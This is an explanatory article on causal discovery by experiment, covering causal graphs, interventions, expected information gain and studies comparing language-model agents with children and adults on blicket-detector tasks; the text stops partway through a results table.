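# Language-model agents as experimenters: can they discover hidden causal structure?

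## What does it mean to discover a hidden causal structure by experiment?

Causal discovery means working out which parts of a system affect which others. Scientists do it with records and experiments, and statisticians have been writing algorithms for it for decades. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave the task to language-model agents. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when it works in steps, each time reading what has happened so far, choosing an action and seeing the result. The groups built small artificial worlds whose causes and effects they knew but the agent did not, and let the agent choose its own experiments.

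### Correlation, causation and causal graphs

Windscreen wipers mostly run when it rains. Someone with a long record of rain, wet windscreens and running wipers could predict any one of the three from the other two and still not know which causes which. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a record fits both the ordinary explanation and an absurd one, in which the wipers wet the glass and the wet glass causes rain. An experimenter can settle the matter by wetting the glass with a hose, or keeping it dry in a garage, and checking whether the chance of rain outside changes.

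If wiper use is correlated with rain, then rain is correlated with wiper use, but causation has a direction. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) define X as a cause of Y if forcing X to one value rather than another changes the probabilities of Y, for at least one pair of values. X is a direct cause of Y if forcing its value can still change those probabilities while the experimenter holds every other variable fixed. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. In the wiper example, the graph is rain → wet glass → wipers. It has no arrow from rain to wipers because rain doesn't affect whether drivers use their wipers if the glass stays dry. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph leaves out wet glass, the arrow goes straight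 from rain to wipers.

A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write it as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ ("parents") are the direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ stands for chance and for whatever the model leaves out, and fᵢ is a fixed rule that computes Xᵢ from them. The model also includes the probabilities of the U terms. The sign := means "takes the value of", and unlike an equation in algebra it does not work in reverse. For the car, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations might be:

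- Rain := U₁
- Wet := 1 if Rain = 1 or U₂ = 1 (dew)
- Wipers := 1 if Wet = 1 and U₃ = 1 (the driver notices)

The equations contain more information than the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill whose flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). The graph has one arrow from the gas to the flame and another from the igniter to the flame, and it would have the same arrows if either alone were enough to produce a flame.

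### Seeing and doing

Observing that X = x selects the cases in which X happened to have that value, whereas an intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside the system. In an SCM, the intervention replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged, which removes the arrows into X from the graph.

The two can give very different numbers. Suppose it rains on one morning in five, rain always wets the windscreen, and dew wets it on one dry morning in ten. The windscreen is then wet on 28% of mornings, including the 20% when it rains, so someone who sees it wet can put the chance of rain at 20/28, or about 71%. Someone who has just hosed it down should put the chance at the usual 20%, because hosing cuts the link between the weather and the state of the windscreen. The link from the windscreen to the wipers is intact, so the wipers will still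 come on.

A hard intervention forces a variable to a chosen value, whatever its causes. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation that takes place in a simulated crystal laboratory, uses a softer kind called a shift. The agent's chosen value v replaces only the constant term of the variable's equation, so the direct causes p still contribute with their weights wₚ. In the linear case, X := v + Σ wₚp. Similarly, turning up a heater in a draughty room raises the temperature, but the weather still affects it. An agent that mistakes one kind of intervention for the other will misread its results.

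### Why watching can leave the direction open

Take two lights on a panel, A and B. Each is on half the time, and they match nine times out of ten. Perhaps the wiring is A → B: A comes on at random and B copies it with 90% reliability. Perhaps it is B → A, with the roles exchanged. Either way both lights are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each is on alone 5% of the time. This is no accident of the numbers. Bayes' law gives

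P(A) P(B | A) = P(A, B) = P(B) P(A | B)

and so, as Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, explain, the probabilities that fill in one graph completely determine those that fill in the other. A longer record makes the table more exact and brings the answer no closer.

Suppose an experimenter now forces A on. If the wiring is A → B, light B will be on 90% of the time. If it is B → A, the intervention overrides B's effect on A, and B will still be on 50% of the time. The experimenter can identify the wiring with this one intervention, repeated often enough to tell 90% from 50%.

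Graphs that imply the same statistical independences are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl give a simple test for this. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, which are variables where arrows from two unlinked causes meet. Rain → wet glass → wipers is equivalent to the same chain reversed, and also to a graph in which wet glass causes both rain and wipers. In all three, once you know whether the glass is wet, you learn nothing more about the wipers from hearing that it rained. In the graph rain → wet glass ← wipers, rain and wipers would be unrelated overall and related only among wet windscreens. Observation can therefore distinguish this graph from the other three, and in larger systems it can often determine the direction of many arrows this way. Determining the rest requires an intervention or a further assumption.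 Mooij and colleagues study methods that rely on further assumptions. These methods try to tell from the shape of the data whether, say, altitude determines temperature or temperature determines altitude, and each assumes something about the form causal equations tend to take.

The panel could also be wired a third way, with a hidden switch C driving both lights. If each light copied C a little under 95% of the time, the table of observations would again be the same. C is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together though neither affects the other. In an example that Mooij and colleagues discuss, countries with more breeding storks have more human births, and the obvious confounder is land area. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe the same problem in genetics, where the activity of two genes correlates equally well with some trait. Knocking out one gene reduces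 the trait, but knocking out the other does nothing, because a common cause produced its correlation with the trait.

A possible confounder can mean more experiments are needed. If forcing A on leaves light B at 50%, the wiring may be B → A or it may be the hidden switch, and the experimenter has to force B as well to find out which. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, explain that intervening on a variable gives information about what it influences but hides what influences it. They also show that, when there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, an experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time may need N − 1 experiments to find the whole graph for N variables (where N is more than two), while one who can randomise any number at once needs at most log₂(N) + 1, counting a round of plain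 observation as an experiment. For eight variables, these limits are seven and four experiments, so the choice of experiment matters even when every experiment is perfectly accurate.

### A language model in a loop

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, but a fairly ordinary program around it can make it an experimenter. The program sends the model a description of the task and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model returns an action, which the program carries out in the simulated world. The program then adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. This repeats until the agent stops on its own or runs out of steps, and then it gives a final answer.

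*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) sets a typical task. The agent starts with the names of the variables, a table of observations and a budget of hard interventions. At each turn it must reply with exactly one command, such as intervening on a named variable. The episode ends when the agent submits a graph or reaches the limit of 16 turns, or 32 if it also has statistical tools. Other evaluations require a different final answer. In Yang and colleagues' evaluation, the agent must make a prediction about a crystal it has not experimented on and give the graph and equations behind that prediction.

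The model receives the full record every time, so an agent that repeats a test or overlooks a result does so with that information in the text it has just received. The agent also has to decide when it has seen enough, which a teacher would normally decide in a classroom exercise.

Such agents attract interest partly because of their use in research. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* that by 2024 scientists had used them to design new antibody fragments and to carry out the whole cycle of running machine-learning experiments and writing them up. Yang and colleagues consider what such a system does when asked whether temperature affects a crystal's resonance frequency. It may retrieve the answer from what people have written, or it may measure, intervene and infer. Retrieval helps little when nobody has written the answer yet.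 Researchers disagree about whether training on text prepares a model for anything beyond retrieval. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) side with those who think that language models mostly pass on causal knowledge people have already gathered. By contrast, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that a learner can, at least in principle, learn strategies for experimenting from passive data, meaning data not generated by its own actions.

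### The blicket machine

A test of discovery needs a problem whose answer is not in any text. The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced one in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. Their blicket detector is a box that lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Blickets look like any other object, so the child has to find them by trying objects on the box.

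The machine follows one of two rules. Under the disjunctive rule (OR) it switches on when any blicket is on it. Under the conjunctive rule (AND) it switches on only when all the blickets are on it together. With blickets 1 and 2 the equations are

- OR: Light := 1 if X₁ = 1 or X₂ = 1
- AND: Light := 1 if X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1

where Xᵢ = 1 means that object i is on the machine. The causal graph is the same in both cases, with an arrow to the light from each blicket, and only the equation differs. The direction of the arrows is never in doubt, since nobody supposes that the light moves the objects, and the standard machine has no chance element and no confounder. That makes it a much easier world than the panel of lights. What the agent has to find is which arrows exist and how the causes combine.

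GX-Chen and colleagues turned the machine into a text game. The agent types commands to put an object on the machine or take it off, one object per step, and after each step it reads whether the light is on. It can take up to 32 steps or stop early, and then it answers whether each object is a blicket. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, give people and models a nearly identical game and also ask them for the rule. They call the objects "nexioms" so that familiarity with earlier blicket studies helps less.

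GX-Chen and colleagues print a sample episode with three objects, numbered 0 to 2. Objects 1 and 2 are blickets and the rule is AND. The last column of the table counts the explanations that still fit after each step. There are eleven to begin with: seven possible sets of blickets under each rule, less three duplicates, because with a single blicket OR and AND come to the same thing. (Published counts run higher, since they keep the duplicates and the case of no blickets at all.)

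| Step | Action | On the machine | Light | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | put 0 on | 0 | off | 7 |
| 2 | put 1 on | 0, 1 | off | 4 |
| 3 | put 2 on | 0, 1, 2 | on | 4 |
| 4 | take 0 off | 1, 2 | on | 2 |
| 5 | take 1 off | 2 | off | 1 |
| 6 | put 1 on | 1, 2 | on | 1 |
| 7 | take 2 off | 1 | off | 1 |
| 8 | take 1 off | none | off | 1 |
| 9 | put 2 on | 2 | off | 1 |
| 10 | put 1 on | 1, 2 | on | 1 |

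The light first comes on at step 3, but this result rules out nothing. Some object must be a blicket, and steps 1 and 2 had already shown that no combination of objects 0 and 1 is enough, so the light was bound to come on once all three objects were on the machine. The possibility that object 2 works the machine by itself isn't ruled out until step 5, when object 2 is alone on the machine and the light is off. Steps 4 and 5 are controlled experiments, each changing one object while leaving the others in place, and together they settle the question. The next five steps could each have only one result, although an agent that suspected the machine was unreliable would have had some reason to take them. Evaluators measure the difference between steps like 5 and steps like 6 as information gain, which is how much a result reduces uncertainty.

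The AND rule is harder for a learner than the OR rule. Under OR, a learner can find every blicket by putting objects on the machine one at a time, because each blicket lights it alone. Under AND with two blickets, the same procedure never lights the machine. Samiei and colleagues observe that even when A and B together switch the machine on, the cause may be A alone, B alone or the pair, and the learner needs further tests to tell which.

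## How can one tell whether an experiment was informative?

An experiment is informative if its result narrows down what could be true. To put a number on this, an evaluator needs a list of the possible explanations, a probability for each, and a measure of the uncertainty those probabilities leave. The standard measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability of explanation h, and the sum runs over the whole list. Entropy is measured in bits. If n explanations are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, so eight explanations leave 3 bits of uncertainty, two leave 1 bit and one leaves none. Unequal probabilities leave less, so two explanations with probabilities of 90% and 10% leave only 0.47 bits.

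### Gain and expected gain

The information gain of a result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Samiei and colleagues treat all explanations as equally likely, so the gain is log₂(explanations before ÷ explanations after), and a result that rules out half the explanations gives 1 bit. In the ten-step episode with objects 0, 1 and 2, the first five steps gave 0.65, 0.81, 0, 1 and 1 bits, and the last five gave none, for a total of 3.46 bits. Any agent that narrows eleven explanations to one gains the same total, so quick and slow agents differ only in how many tests they use.

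Information gain can be negative when the starting probabilities are unequal. Evidence that moves someone from 90% confidence in one of two explanations to even odds raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though that person has learned something.

An experimenter has to choose a test before seeing its result. The expected information gain (EIG) averages the gain over the possible results, weighting each by its probability:

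EIG(x) = Σ p(y | x) × [H(before) − H(after seeing y)]

where x is the test and the sum runs over its possible results y. This average is never negative. The idea dates from the 1950s, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review how statisticians now use it to plan experiments in fields from psychology to physics.

The formula becomes simpler when each explanation fully determines the result of every test. *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search* (Nelson, Meder and Jones, 2018) proves that the expected gain of a test then equals the entropy of its result. The best test is therefore the one whose result is hardest to predict, and a test with two possible results has an expected gain of at most 1 bit.

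### Three objects and eleven explanations

Call the objects on a blicket machine A, B and C. The eleven possible explanations are:

- a single blicket, under either rule: A, B or C (3)
- several blickets under the OR rule: AB, AC, BC or ABC (4)
- several blickets under the AND rule: AB, AC, BC or ABC (4)

If all eleven are equally likely, the starting entropy is log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits.

Suppose the experimenter tests A alone. The light comes on under four explanations: A is the only blicket, or the rule is OR and the blickets are AB, AC or ABC. It stays off under the other seven. The expected gain is

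(4/11) × log₂(11/4) + (7/11) × log₂(11/7) = 0.95 bits

Testing A and B together reverses the counts. The light comes on under seven explanations: A is the only blicket, B is the only blicket, the rule is OR (all four possible sets contain A or B), or the rule is AND and the blickets are A and B. It stays off under the other four: C is the only blicket, or the rule is AND and the blickets are AC, BC or ABC. The expected information gain is again 0.95 bits.

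If A alone has left the machine off, seven explanations remain: B only, C only, BC under OR, and the four AND sets. Testing B alone would light the machine under two of them (B only and BC under OR), a two-to-five split. Testing A and B together would light it under those two and under AB with AND, a more even three-to-four split.

| Test | On / off at the start | Expected gain (bits) | On / off after A alone fails | Expected gain (bits) |
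|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 7 | 0.95 | 0 / 7 | 0 |
| B | 4 / 7 | 0.95 | 2 / 5 | 0.86 |
| A with B | 7 / 4 | 0.95 | 3 / 4 | 0.99 |
| B with C | 7 / 4 | 0.95 | 4 / 3 | 0.99 |
| A, B and C | 11 / 0 | 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 |

An evaluator can't score a test without the record of the tests before it. After A has failed to light the machine alone, testing it again with another object can still be informative, because A may be half of an AND pair. If A alone had lit the machine, B alone would be a better next test than A with B. Testing B alone would give a full bit of information, while A with B would be certain to light the machine and would give none.

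GX-Chen et al. and Samiei et al. count 2^(N+1) explanations for N objects because they keep the duplicates and the empty set under each rule. This gives 16 explanations instead of 11 for three objects, and 32 instead of 26 for four. The choice can change a score. If a machine with no blickets never lights, testing all three objects together has an expected gain of 0.54 bits under the larger count, because the light might stay off and rule out every explanation except the two empty sets.

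In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave four- and five-year-olds an on-screen blicket machine. They too count eleven explanations, but their AND rule is looser because any two blickets light the machine, even when there are three.

### Redundant tests

A test is redundant if its expected gain is zero, which happens when every remaining explanation predicts the same result. On a machine with no element of chance, repeating a test is redundant, and so is any test after only one explanation remains. *Sources of developmental change in the efficiency of information* found that children were more likely than adults to keep searching past that point.

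When outcomes are partly random, repeating a test can be worthwhile. On the two-light panel, if the wirings A → B and B → A are equally likely, forcing A on once has an expected gain of only 0.15 bits, and repeating the test gives more information.

Even without chance, a zero-gain step isn't always a mistake. In GX-Chen and colleagues' game, every move of a single object counts as a step, whereas Samiei and colleagues let participants arrange the objects before running a test. If A alone has just lit the machine, the useful tests are B alone and C alone, and each is two moves away. To reach B alone, the agent must first either take A off or add B. It already knows what the light will do in both cases, so the first move is necessary even though it gains no information.

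### The oracle and its short horizon

GX-Chen and colleagues compare their agents with a program called the InfoGain Oracle. At each step it computes the expected gain of every available action, takes the action with the highest, and drops the explanations that the result rules out. Its advantage over the agents is that it has a complete list of explanations and calculates exactly. Despite its name, it isn't given the answer. Deb and colleagues instead use "oracle" for a baseline that submits the true graph to mark the highest possible score.

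The InfoGain Oracle looks one step ahead, and its designers call it an approximate upper bound. With three objects and a free choice of test, looking further ahead would not help. Choosing the test with the highest expected information gain each time identifies the correct explanation in 39/11 tests on average, or about 3.55, which is the minimum possible with eleven equally likely explanations and two possible results per test. Kosoy and colleagues computed the same minimum for their version of the machine. They report 3.72 for a policy meant to maximise information gain at each step, but their decision tree for that policy tests a second single object after the first has failed, when testing a pair would have provided more information.

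In some other settings, choosing one step at a time does work less well than planning ahead. Nelson and colleagues describe a guessing game with eight equally likely items and a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. One question has the highest expected gain because it splits the items four and four, but the best available follow-up then splits the remaining four three to one. Starting with a slightly less even split leaves better follow-ups. The one-step rule needs 3.25 questions on average, and the best plan needs 3.125. This gap exists because the list of questions is limited. If a player could ask about any subset of the items, the one-step rule would do as well as the best plan. In games of this kind with n items, the one-step rule never needs more than ln n + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, or about three times as many for eight items.

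The same thing can happen on the blicket machine if the agent moves one object at a time. Once A alone has lit the machine, every possible next move has an expected gain of zero, so a strict one-step maximiser needs a rule for breaking ties. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their oracle nevertheless narrowed the possibilities to a single explanation every time.

People also seem to plan only one step ahead. *Children's information-search strategies* (Török, Stanciu and Ruggeri, 2024) reports that children and adults both searched one step at a time in *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults* (Meder, Nelson and colleagues), which used problems where the one-step choice is not the best. An agent that falls short of the oracle may have a worse problem than a failure to plan, because the oracle doesn't plan either.

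### What the measure takes for granted

All these numbers depend on which explanations are on the list. Many of the children whom Kosoy and colleagues observed put the same objects on the machine in a different order, and some appeared to be checking whether it worked every time. Both tests have zero gain if the list contains only OR and AND rules, but they are sensible experiments for a child who hasn't ruled out that order matters or that the machine is unreliable.

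An incomplete list can also mislead the experimenter. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of someone who assumes that a relationship is a straight line and wants to know its slope. The expected gain is always highest at the two ends of the range, so the experimenter never measures the middle and will not find out if the relationship is really a curve. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious rule. It imagines an opponent who can shift the true process a limited distance from the assumed model, and chooses the experiments with the best worst-case gain. This protects against moderate errors in the model, but the guaranteed gain shrinks as trust in the model falls, and with no trust it is zero for every experiment.

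The list of possible explanations is sometimes impossible to write down or too long to use. Eight objects on a blicket machine give 512 explanations by the published count, which a computer can go through in an instant. But six variables can form about 3.8 million causal graphs without feedback loops, before counting the possible equations. In open-ended research, the right explanation may be one nobody has thought of, and Török and colleagues doubt that the framework extends to exploration in completely new situations. In such cases, an evaluator can use measures that don't need a full list, such as the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests.

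The measure also needs a prior, meaning the probability of each explanation before any test. Evaluators of blicket games usually make all explanations equally likely, but the agent may not. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that language models start with a prior skewed towards OR rules. Suppose an agent spreads 90% of its belief evenly over the seven explanations in which one blicket is enough and 10% over the four AND sets. After A alone fails, its expected gain is 1.00 bits for testing B alone and 0.98 for testing A with B. The margin is small, but it reverses the order in the table. Given its prior, the agent is right to test B alone. The evaluator marks this down as a poor choice of experiment, although the fault lies in the prior. The score still measures how much the test contributed to solving the evaluator's problem, but it can't by itself show why the agent chose that test.

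### Answers, mechanisms and tests

Evaluations of these agents can score the final answer, the mechanism behind it, or the tests that led to it. Suppose B and C are the blickets and the rule is AND. An agent that names B and C but believes the rule is OR gets full marks in GX-Chen and colleagues' quiz, because the quiz doesn't cover the rule. Samiei and colleagues do ask for the rule, and they also report how often agents get both the blickets and the rule right. In worlds with many variables, the mechanism is a graph with its equations, which Yang and colleagues score separately from the agent's prediction.

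An agent can also reach the correct answer by luck. If an agent in this example tests A, then A with B, then B with C, the explanation could still be either C alone or B and C together. An agent that stops there and guesses will be right half the time. Another agent might run every test it needs and then misread the results. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu and Peng (2026) therefore examine the record of each agent's actions to separate mistakes in designing experiments from mistakes in inference.

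Török and colleagues draw a similar distinction for children. They separate success (finding the answer) from effectiveness (how few questions it took) and efficiency (the expected gain of the questions). In their example, a player has to find one monster among eight. Halving the group each time always takes three questions. The same strategy of asking about one monster at a time may take two questions or seven, depending on luck.

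Averaging the expected gain over a whole game doesn't entirely remove the effect of luck. A question about one monster has an expected gain of 0.54 bits when eight remain and 1 bit when two remain. The unlucky player, who keeps asking until few monsters remain, therefore averages 0.75 bits per question, while the lucky one averages only 0.57. Török and colleagues advise researchers to account for the number of questions when comparing such averages. GX-Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by plotting how many explanations remain after each action, which lets them compare agents at the same point in the game.

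## How well do agents explore in the blicket test, compared with people?

Young children go on experimenting with a blicket machine well after they have made it work. Kosoy and colleagues tested 85 four- and five-year-olds at a science museum, using an on-screen machine and three objects, two of which were blickets. The children first watched a video of two other machines. For about half of them, the video made clear that one machine followed an OR rule and the other an AND rule, while for the rest it left the rules unclear. The average child lit the new machine in under 30 seconds but played for about three minutes in total. Children ran about as many tests on an AND machine (12.45 on average) as on an OR machine (12.39), although an OR machine is easier to light.

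The children did not explore efficiently. The best possible plan for this machine needs about 3.5 tests on average. Children who had seen both rules in the video ran 14, and 71% of them collected enough evidence to work out which objects were blickets. Only 32% of the other children did. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering many more possibilities than the two rules. About two-thirds tried the same objects in a different order, and more than one in six tested the machine with nothing on it.

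Somewhat older children also explore differently from adults. *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023) compared 54 children, aged nine on average, with 50 adults in a task where they ran tests to discover hidden causal rules. The children ran more elaborate tests than the adults and guessed substantially more complex rules.

### Adults and the AND rule

In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues chose the experiments for the participants. Four- and five-year-olds or university students watched an experimenter put objects on a blicket machine. In the AND condition, objects A, B and C each failed to light the machine alone, but A and C lit it together. A reliable OR machine, which needs only one blicket, could not behave like that. The experimenter then tested three new objects, D, E and F, on the same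 machine. D failed alone three times, E failed alone once, and D and F together lit the machine twice. These results imply that D and F are both blickets if the machine needs two, but that only F is if one is enough.

After seeing an AND machine, the children called D a blicket about 66% of the time and the adults only 24%. When the first demonstration showed an OR machine instead, both groups mostly said, correctly, that D was not a blicket.

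In a second experiment, Lucas and colleagues also asked people to choose objects that would make the machine go, because the adults might have understood the machine but not liked to call something a blicket if it couldn't work alone. After the AND demonstrations, 21 of 25 children chose several objects, while 18 of 28 adults chose one. A third experiment replaced the machine with a toy bear that sneezed at certain flowers. All 27 students saw evidence for an AND rule. When asked which flowers were of the kind that made the bear sneeze, none included the flower that corresponded to D.

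Lucas and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to these answers. One of its parameters is a threshold, roughly the number of blickets needed to activate the machine. The adults' answers matched a learner who starts out almost certain that one blicket is enough (a mean threshold of 0.2, with a variance of 0.05), while the children's matched a learner who starts out much less certain of this (a mean of 1.2, with a variance of 1.9).

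*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports that children and adults both began by assuming that a combination was the less likely explanation, but children changed their minds more quickly when the evidence favoured it. Wente (2017) tested whether the earlier results held more widely and found the same pattern among low-income families in Peru and the United States. Flexibility doesn't simply decline with age, though. In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (2017), Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues found that on problems about people's behaviour, preschoolers and adolescents accepted an unusual explanation more readily than six-year-olds or adults did.

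### Language models at the machine

In the first blicket tests on language models, GPT-3 and PaLM, two models from the early 2020s, could not work out causal structure from observations alone, as Alderete and colleagues note. GX-Chen and colleagues let later models experiment with a text version of the machine. Each test had four or eight objects, two of them blickets, and a limit of 32 steps. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, and smaller ones such as Google's Gemma 3. Deepseek-chat answers directly, while deepseek-reasoner is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

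An agent succeeded only if it classified every object correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions and several prompting styles, such as asking the model to reflect on its plan before acting. They ran at least 16 trials of each combination. Even with each model's best combination, scores fell when the number of objects rose from four to eight, and were lower under AND than under OR. The InfoGain Oracle got every answer right under both rules.

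The agents did poorly partly because of how they explored. GX-Chen and colleagues report each agent's progress by the end as a score from 0 to 1. For the eight-object game, the table below converts the average scores back into the number of explanations that remained, out of 512.

| Explorer | Left under OR | Left under AND |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGain Oracle | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 40 |
| deepseek-chat | 13 | 34 |
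| deepseek-reasoner | 23 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 104 |
| Random moves | 30 | 64 |

Under the AND rule, deepseek-reasoner did no better than an agent that moved objects at random, and GPT-4o-mini did worse than random under both rules. The results varied widely from run to run, so a few very poor runs account for much of some averages. The random agent also had the advantage of always using its full 32 steps, while GPT-4o could stop early. In the AND games that GX-Chen and colleagues saved for a later test, GPT-4o stopped after 19 steps on average, often with dozens of explanations not yet ruled out, judging by the table.

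The four-object game is a poor test of exploration. Random moves cut its 32 possible explanations to about two on average, so an agent can rule out most explanations without planning.

### Is AND simply harder?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that AND rules are not inherently harder, because the oracle solves both. In their saved games, the oracle needed slightly fewer steps under AND (12.7 on average, against 14.6 under OR). But the random agent, which has no beliefs about rules, left twice as many explanations open under AND.

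The starting position probably explains this. An agent can find the blickets under OR by adding one object at a time to an empty machine. Under AND, it can start with a full machine and take off one object at a time, putting each back before removing the next, because removing any blicket turns the light off. In GX-Chen and colleagues' game, each object has only a one-in-ten chance of starting on the machine, so an agent begins close to the arrangements that are most useful under OR and far from those that are most useful under AND.

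GX-Chen and colleagues correct for such differences by measuring how much of the gap between the random agent and the oracle each model closes. GPT-4o closes 98% of it under OR and 38% under AND, so the awkward starting position doesn't fully explain its difficulty with AND rules. Deepseek-chat closes 58% under OR and 47% under AND, a small difference given how much its runs varied. GPT-4o-mini falls further below the random agent under OR than under AND. GPT-4o's exploration therefore shows a clear bias towards OR, but this bias is much less clear in some of the other models.

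In one of deepseek-reasoner's failed trials, objects 5 and 7 were the blickets and the rule was AND. According to the model's own summary, object 0 was on the machine at the start, and the agent added objects 1 to 7 in turn. The light came on only when it added object 7, went out when it took object 7 off, and came on again when it put object 7 back. The agent concluded that object 7 was the only blicket and that one blicket was probably enough. If those were all its tests, 128 explanations still fitted the evidence, and in all but one of them, object 7 needs at least one other object. Testing object 7 alone would have shown whether it worked by itself, and taking off the others one at a time would then have identified its partner.

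Across models, prompts and rules, information gain was the best predictor of success in the eight-object game. The number of different arrangements an agent tried was a weaker predictor. Agents that took more steps tended to do worse, which GX-Chen and colleagues read as a hint that models have a good sense of when they have explored enough. That reading is doubtful because the comparison mixes games under both rules, and agents may take more steps when a game is hard or when they are making little progress.

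### Giving every model the same evidence

To separate exploring from drawing conclusions, GX-Chen and colleagues gave every model the same records of finished games. The records came from GPT-4o, the oracle, the random agent, and a simple program that favoured objects it had moved less often. Under the AND rule, every model answered better from the oracle's records than from GPT-4o's, so poor exploration was causing some of their wrong answers.

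Agents also had trouble interpreting evidence, not just collecting it. The oracle's records are consistent with only one of the evaluators' explanations, but even when given these, only deepseek-reasoner came close to a perfect score under AND. Its own exploration of an AND machine was no better than chance. GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR with the oracle's records. In one printed example, it wrongly claimed that one object had lit the machine alone, and then concluded that the other blicket was not a blicket.

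More reasoning does not reliably lead to better experiments. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, at different reasoning settings. Under AND, the models eliminated explanations more slowly at the higher settings than at the lower ones. The researchers suggest that the models may have been overfitted to the kinds of task they were trained on, or that longer reasoning strengthens the preference for OR. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* used a different task and measured how well models chose evidence separately from how well they interpreted it. Longer reasoning greatly improved their interpretation of evidence but only modestly improved their choice of it.

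Reasoning models have done better in a more open-ended game, Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements to discover new ones. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* found that most models did worse than people at this game, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as the exception. The paper attributes GPT-4o's poor exploration to quick and shallow reasoning. But the goal of the game is to discover as many things as possible, so a player can do well without designing a test that separates two explanations.

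GX-Chen and colleagues also gave models a text version of Lucas and colleagues' demonstrations. Most models answered as the adults had. Even after evidence for an AND machine, they tended to deny that the object corresponding to D was a blicket, whereas four-year-olds tended to accept that it was.

In three-object games, the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the OR rule than under the AND rule, while the children Kosoy and colleagues observed explored about equally under both. GX-Chen and colleagues see the models' behaviour as a sign of bias. But Kosoy and colleagues' ideal learners also needed more tests under AND, so in this respect the models resemble an efficient experimenter more than the children do. The number of tests should depend on what the results have already ruled out, so an agent makes a mistake if it stops while several explanations still fit.

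### Adults who choose their own tests

The adults in Lucas and colleagues' experiments only watched, whereas the language models in GX-Chen and colleagues' game ran their own tests. Samiei and colleagues made the comparison fairer by letting adults experiment too. They split 306 adults into six groups of 51, one for each combination of three conditions and two rules. In the active condition, people chose their own tests and saw the results. Six language models played the same game 24 times under each rule. The table shows how often the adults and three of the models identified both the blickets and the rule correctly.

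| Player | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, active condition | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| gpt-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

OpenAI's gpt-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, and its lead under AND is unlikely to be due to chance. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the best human participants, who made no mistakes under AND. That comparison is demanding because those participants were selected for their high scores. Deepseek-reasoner never failed under OR but failed two times out of three under AND.

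Adults ran an average of 9.6 tests under AND and 6.4 under OR. The models also ran more tests under AND than under OR, and the same was true when counting only the players, human or model, who answered correctly. These numbers are not comparable with the 19 steps GPT-4o took in GX-Chen and colleagues' game, where moving a single object counts as a step.

The way people searched also depended on the rule. Under OR, they mostly tested one or two objects at a time and gained nearly all the available information within a few tests. Under AND, the average adult began with single objects and gradually moved on to pairs, while the best participants soon settled on well-chosen combinations. The stronger models, such as gpt-5, explored in a partly similar way, but models in general often explored less efficiently than people. When a model got the blickets wrong, it usually misclassified just one object,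 which was less common among people. Under AND, 16% of the adults got both the rule and the blickets wrong, and another 16% got the rule right but the blickets wrong.

### Does it help to choose one's own tests?

Samiei and colleagues used the other two conditions to test whether people learn more from experiments they choose themselves. Each participant in these conditions was matched with a partner from the active condition. "Passive observers" only watched their partner's tests and results. "Passive proposers" thought up their own tests but saw the results of their partner's tests instead.

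| Condition, under AND | Found the blickets | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Passive observer | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Passive proposer | 0.12 | 0.57 |

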